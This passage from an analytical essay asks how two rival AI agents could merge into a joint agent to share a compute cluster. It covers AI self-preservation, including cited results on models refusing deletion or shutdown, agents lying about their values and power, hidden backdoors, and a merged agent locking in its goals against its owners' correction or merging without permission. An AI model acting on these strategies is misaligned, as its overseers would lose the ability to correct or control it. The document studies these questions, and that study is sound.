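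However, this depends on the networks sharing a base model, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as perhaps the most critical condition for success. Two agents from rival companies usually wouldn't share one. Even with a shared base, conflicting training can spoil the result. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, 2025) tested six merging methods on models that may have learned overlapping or conflicting objectives, and found that most of the more sophisticated methods brought no notable improvement over the base model.

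S and F could instead train J from scratch, or retrain an existing model, to make the choices that maximize the weighted sum. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to situations outside the training data. So S and F could probably use current methods to give J a rough compromise between their goals, but not a precise one. With the square-root utilities, a weight of 0.55 on S gives S 60 percent of the cluster and a weight of 0.50 gives it half, and the inconsistencies in current models are large enough to hide that difference.

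### Goals about oneself

Some goals refer to the agent that has them. S might want to survive, or to control machines itself rather than just have them used for purposes it cares about. Such an agent may believe a merger would end its existence.

*Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent's utility depends on what it perceives, such as a reward signal reaching its own sensors. The second has a fixed utility function over states of the world that includes a detailed description of the agent itself. The third has a utility function that changes as it makes observations, so that it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same things.

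Only the fixed function fits directly into a weighted sum. "The program with this exact code keeps running" is a fact about the world, and J can value it as easily as any other fact. But S and F have to replace the word "me" with that description before they build J. If they copied S's goal into J unchanged, "my hours" would mean J's hours rather than S's.

The perception-based design causes trouble even without a merger. Suppose such an agent is about to copy itself, and one copy will later choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before copying, the agent wants that copy to choose the 2 units, but the copy will take the 1 unit because it no longer feels what the other feels. The original would therefore want to rewrite itself as a different kind of agent before copying. An agent with changing values also has a reason to freeze them, because keeping them fixed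 would better serve its present values. Both kinds of agent could therefore turn themselves into agents that can merge, but each would be choosing a new goal and might not choose the one F expects.

Even when a weighted sum can represent self-regarding goals, there may be no merger that both agents prefer to fighting. Suppose S and F each value their own continued existence at v, in addition to what they get from the cluster, and the loser of a fight is permanently destroyed. By fighting today, S can expect 0.6 × (9 + v) and F can expect 0.4 × (9 + v), for a total of 9 + v. If the merger deletes both originals, they have only the cluster's 10 to share, so they can't both gain if v is more than 1.

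If J also has the goal of keeping both original programs running, the merger is worth 10 + 2v in total and a deal always exists. With v = 3, for example, a merger that deletes the originals is impossible, but one that preserves them works if the chance that J adopts S's goal for the cluster is between 42 and 82 percent. The original programs would need to run where they can't interfere with J, since they would still have their old goals.

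Survival may also be a matter of degree. Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Eigenism* that an AI should care about other entities in proportion to how much of its own distinctive pattern they carry, including its memories and character. A strict egoist that cared only about its current running process would see a move to a faster computer as death. On Hendrycks's view, an AI could accept an update that added to its pattern but would resist one that replaced it. If J kept S's and F's memories, each might count it as a partial continuation of itself. With v = 3, a merger that deletes the originals would be worthwhile only if J counted as at least a third of each.

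What an AI counts as itself depends partly on training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, but not on statements about what the model should want. Models that learned to identify with their parameters became 45 percentage points more likely to refuse a proposal to delete those parameters, and models that learned to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to refuse to end it.

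When an identical system was ready to take over, models trained to identify with their goal approved their own shutdown in 95 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for models without this training. J would not be identical, because it would pursue a compromise, and Hao and Ho had taught these models that a new objective makes a different individual. An agent that identifies with its goal might therefore hand over its machines and memories without complaint but still object to the averaging. Developers who wanted S to be able to merge would do better to train it to count J as a continuation of itself.

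### Honest reporting

S and F have to tell each other what they want, and both can gain by lying. The most obvious lie is to exaggerate the scale of one's utility function. If F doubles every value it reports and J takes those values literally, S's share falls from 60 percent to 27 percent. Nobody could detect this lie by watching what F does, because the doubled utility function leads to exactly the same choices.

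The agents can agree to measure both functions on the same scale, such as by giving the whole cluster a value of 1 and no hours a value of 0. F can then lie about the shape of its function. Suppose F has square-root utility but claims that every hour is worth the same to it. J then overestimates what F loses when S gets another hour, and cuts S's share to 37 percent.

S might insist that they agree on the 60/40 split before working out the weights. F's lie would then have no effect at first, but it would benefit F when the cluster grew. If output rose by half, an honest merger would raise S's benefits from 0.6 to 0.9 per period. After F's lie, S would stay at 0.6 and F would get the whole increase, because J would believe that F values each extra unit of output as much as the last, while S values each one less.

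S can compare F's report with F's past choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), researchers had models choose between actions with uncertain results and inferred the models' values from those choices. These revealed preferences predicted later actions much better than the preferences the models stated. Mazeika and colleagues also report that a model may deny favouring the people of one country over another when asked directly, although its many separate choices show that it does. S should therefore trust a long record of F's behaviour more than F's word. The record is most useful if it dates from before F had any reason to think about merging, since F could otherwise easily act as if it had different preferences.

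F's source code is also weak evidence, since F might be running different code. S can protect itself against a fake J by watching its construction, but this doesn't protect S against a false report of what F wanted J to value. If the report is false, J could be built exactly as specified and still have the wrong goal.

Lies about power are harder to deal with, because an agent may lose an advantage by revealing it. F may know of a flaw in S's defences that raises its chance of winning today from 0.4 to 0.6. It would then want at least a 54 percent chance that J adopts its goal, up from 36 percent. If F describes the flaw to prove its claim, S can repair it and go back to the old terms. If F keeps it secret, S has good reason to think that F is bluffing.

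The agents could build a small program that takes F's evidence in private, checks whether the attack would work, and outputs only yes or no. S would have to agree beforehand to give F better terms after a yes, and the program could write those terms into J itself so that S couldn't back out. S would still learn from a yes that a flaw exists, and could break off the talks to look for it. F would therefore want the check to happen too late for S to do this.

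### The handover

Even if both agents were honest, transferring the cluster to J would create a smaller version of the commitment problem that the merger is meant to solve. If S gives its machines to J before F does, F may prefer to attack while S is weak.

Suppose that S controls 60 of the cluster's 100 machines and F controls the other 40, and that each agent's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the machines that the two still control. J can't yet defend itself, so the winner takes J's machines too. The agents have agreed that J will have a 60 percent chance of adopting S's goal. This agreement is worth 6 to S and 4 to F.

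If S handed over everything at once, F would be certain to win a fight and would get 9 instead of 4. If S hands over 10 machines, F's chance of winning rises to 40/90, or 0.444, and a fight is worth 4 to F, the same as not fighting. S can therefore risk handing over at most 10. F can then hand over up to 15 without tempting S to attack. They can keep taking turns until J controls enough of the cluster to protect itself.

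F can take advantage of S without attacking. After S has given up 10 machines, S could get only 5 by fighting, down from 5.4, so F could stop and ask for better terms. If they transfer one machine at a time, S risks at most about 0.04 on each early step. Smaller steps reduce this risk but take longer, and the transfer has to be fast compared with F's growth. If F's upgrade arrives while J is still weak, F's chance of winning rises to about 0.7 and F has a strong reason to abandon the merger.

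S and F can't hand over administrator rights in such small steps, and an agent that gives away a password may keep a copy. The agents could change the cluster's controls so that any important command needs approval from both, then transfer both approval rights to J at the same time. They could also agree that an agent that misses a deadline loses the machines it has already transferred to the other. Neither method helps if F has a hidden way into the system.

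Building J jointly removes the risk that it will favour its builder only if S understands what the two are building. F is the better programmer and would probably do most of the work. Hao and Ho found that models that identified with something copyable, and had control over a successor, tended to build it as their own continuation. The training contained only descriptions of the models themselves and never told them to do this. F might therefore bias J towards itself without intending to cheat. S could ask for a design simple enough for it to check, even if a more complicated one would run the cluster better.

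A trusted third party makes the handover much simpler. The cluster's owner could take both agents' permissions, inspect J, and give J control of all 100 machines in one step. Neither agent would be weaker than the other during the transfer. The owner doesn't have to be smarter than F, as long as it controls the power supply or the access system. But it must be honest, because it briefly holds both agents' permissions, and F might offer it a share of the cluster to stop before giving J control.

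Dai's concern that the last two agents would have no trusted third party applies to agents that rewrite themselves. Two agents that build a new one together can watch the construction themselves, so they need a third party only for the transfer of assets. If the assets are divisible, the agents can transfer them in small steps instead of using a third party. The last two could also leave a third agent unmerged to act as referee, but it would know that its usefulness ended with the merger, so it would have good reason to side with whichever of the two promised to keep it.

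Two remaining agents would probably also be large, with many separate holdings they could exchange in stages. They would therefore be in an easier position than S and F, whose whole dispute is about a single cluster with a few powerful permissions.

### Keeping the weights

Once J controls the cluster, it will keep improving, and each new version has to use the agreed weights. If the weight on S fell by only 0.005 with each new version, it would go from 0.55 to 0.45 after 20 versions, and S and F would have swapped shares.

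In theory, J should guard against this without outside pressure, because it judges each rewrite by the goal it has now. Some evidence suggests that language models have this tendency. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed, and larger models were more opposed to losing the preferences they held most strongly. A capable J might therefore protect the shared goal well. But a capable F might also resist adopting that goal, unless it understood that merging would get it more of what it wants now.

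J may be unable to preserve a goal even if it wants to. It might decide to accept a successor only after proving that the successor will pursue the same goal, but Löb's theorem, which helps two FairBots to cooperate, limits what J can prove. The theorem implies that a consistent system of formal reasoning can't prove that everything it proves is true. If the successor will act on its own proofs, J can't show in general that those proofs are sound unless the successor reasons in a weaker system than J does. Each generation would then have to reason in a weaker system than the last, which defeats the purpose of improving.

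Logicians have found partial ways around this, for example by requiring high probability instead of certainty. Their results apply to idealised reasoners, but an agent built on a neural network doesn't choose its actions by formal proof. In practice, J can instead test each successor and keep a way to undo the change.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) suggests several methods of this kind. Digital error correction can preserve a stored goal almost perfectly for millions of years, and keeping copies in several places protects it from accidents. The stored goal may still stop guiding an agent that keeps learning, especially if the agent's values are spread through many habits of thought rather than written down separately. For important decisions, J could run an unaltered copy of its original version, explain the situation to it, and do what it recommends. J could also ask several copies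 with different experiences and follow the majority.

Voting works very well against random errors. If each of nine copies has an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority have drifted is less than one in a thousand. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a reason to think that many errors are random. They measured how much of a model's error came from giving different answers on different attempts, rather than making the same mistake each time. The inconsistent part grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and combining several attempts reduced it.

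A vote doesn't help if all the copies drift in the same direction. This could easily happen to J, because its copies would learn from the same work. If F's projects gave quicker and clearer results than S's, every copy might gradually come to favour F's. The untouched original protects better against this sort of drift, but it needs to know the date and what J has observed since the merger, as well as the present situation. If S and F began with different beliefs, J's weights were supposed to change as it found out who was right, and if they had different discount factors, the weights were supposed to change with time. Without the date and J's observations, the original would mistake these agreed changes for drift and reverse them.

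### Permission from the owners

S and F don't own the cluster or themselves. If S transfers its company's machines to a joint agent, J, without permission, the company will probably see this as theft and shut J down. Even if the company gives permission, F may hesitate to merge with S if people can still change S's goals.

Many people would regard this obstacle as a good thing, because a merger makes promises reliable by making goals hard to change, and people who aren't sure that an AI has the right goals want to be able to change them. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Nobody had intended it to have these values, and developers can correct such values only if the model lets them. If S and F had similar faults when they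 merged, J would have reason to protect those faults along with the rest of the shared goal.

Some writers expect AIs to get better at coordinating only gradually. People would then see small mergers before large ones and could decide what to allow. Human authority would be a weaker obstacle if agents became able to merge secretly before anyone made rules about mergers.

The companies could also carry out the merger themselves. They might set up J as a joint venture and require both companies to approve any change to its goal, which would protect S's company from a one-sided rewrite. But if either company could withdraw its machines at any time, F's company could wait until its newest model was strong enough to win 70 percent of the cluster and then leave. The owners would then face the same commitment problem as the agents, though they would at least have courts to enforce their contract.

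Each company will want a safety switch that can stop J in an emergency, which makes this harder. They could separate the right to stop J from the right to take back machines. If a stop froze the whole cluster until both companies agreed to restart it, F's company couldn't gain machines by pressing the switch. It could still threaten to press it during an argument over terms, but pressing it would also cut off its own benefits while the cluster was idle.

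### Merging for a single project

S and F could give J control of the cluster and keep their own goals and resources for everything else. This limited merger avoids much of the difficulty because neither agent has to disappear, and they need to agree only on how to value cluster hours, not every possible future. A company is also much more likely to approve a joint scheduler than the loss of its agent.

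Within the project, J would have no reason to renege. It would also make investments that S had refused to make alone, such as the better scheduling program, because it counts the benefit to both agents.

Pooling a small part of their resources can also be worthwhile in itself for two agents. Forethought gives the example of mutual insurance, where people pay into a shared pot that helps whoever falls ill. S and F could let J manage a reserve of hours for whichever of them had an outage, and each would gain even if J controlled nothing else.

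The drawback is that F still exists outside the project, with its old goal and its growing power. J doesn't want to take S's hours, but F does, and it may attack J to get them. A partial merger therefore protects S from F only as well as J can defend the cluster. J would need to improve about as fast as F, which could require upgrades from F that F's company might not want to share.

The lottery that made a full merger possible with linear utilities is also unsafe here. If J adopted S's goal for the cluster, F would get nothing from it and would gain from any attack that had a chance of success. The die roll between the two countries has the same problem, because the loser survives with its own goal and army. S and F would instead have to give J a goal that produces a steady split. With a 60/40 split, F would attack only if its chance of winning were above 0.444.

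J can still make a large difference if it defends the cluster better than S could. Suppose F would win against S with probability 0.7, but J's defences cut this to 0.5. An attack is then worth 4.5 to F and F's share is worth 4, so a penalty of a little over 0.5 is enough to deter F, compared with more than 2.3 under the ordinary contract. F's other dealings with S, or with S's company, might well be worth the smaller amount to F.
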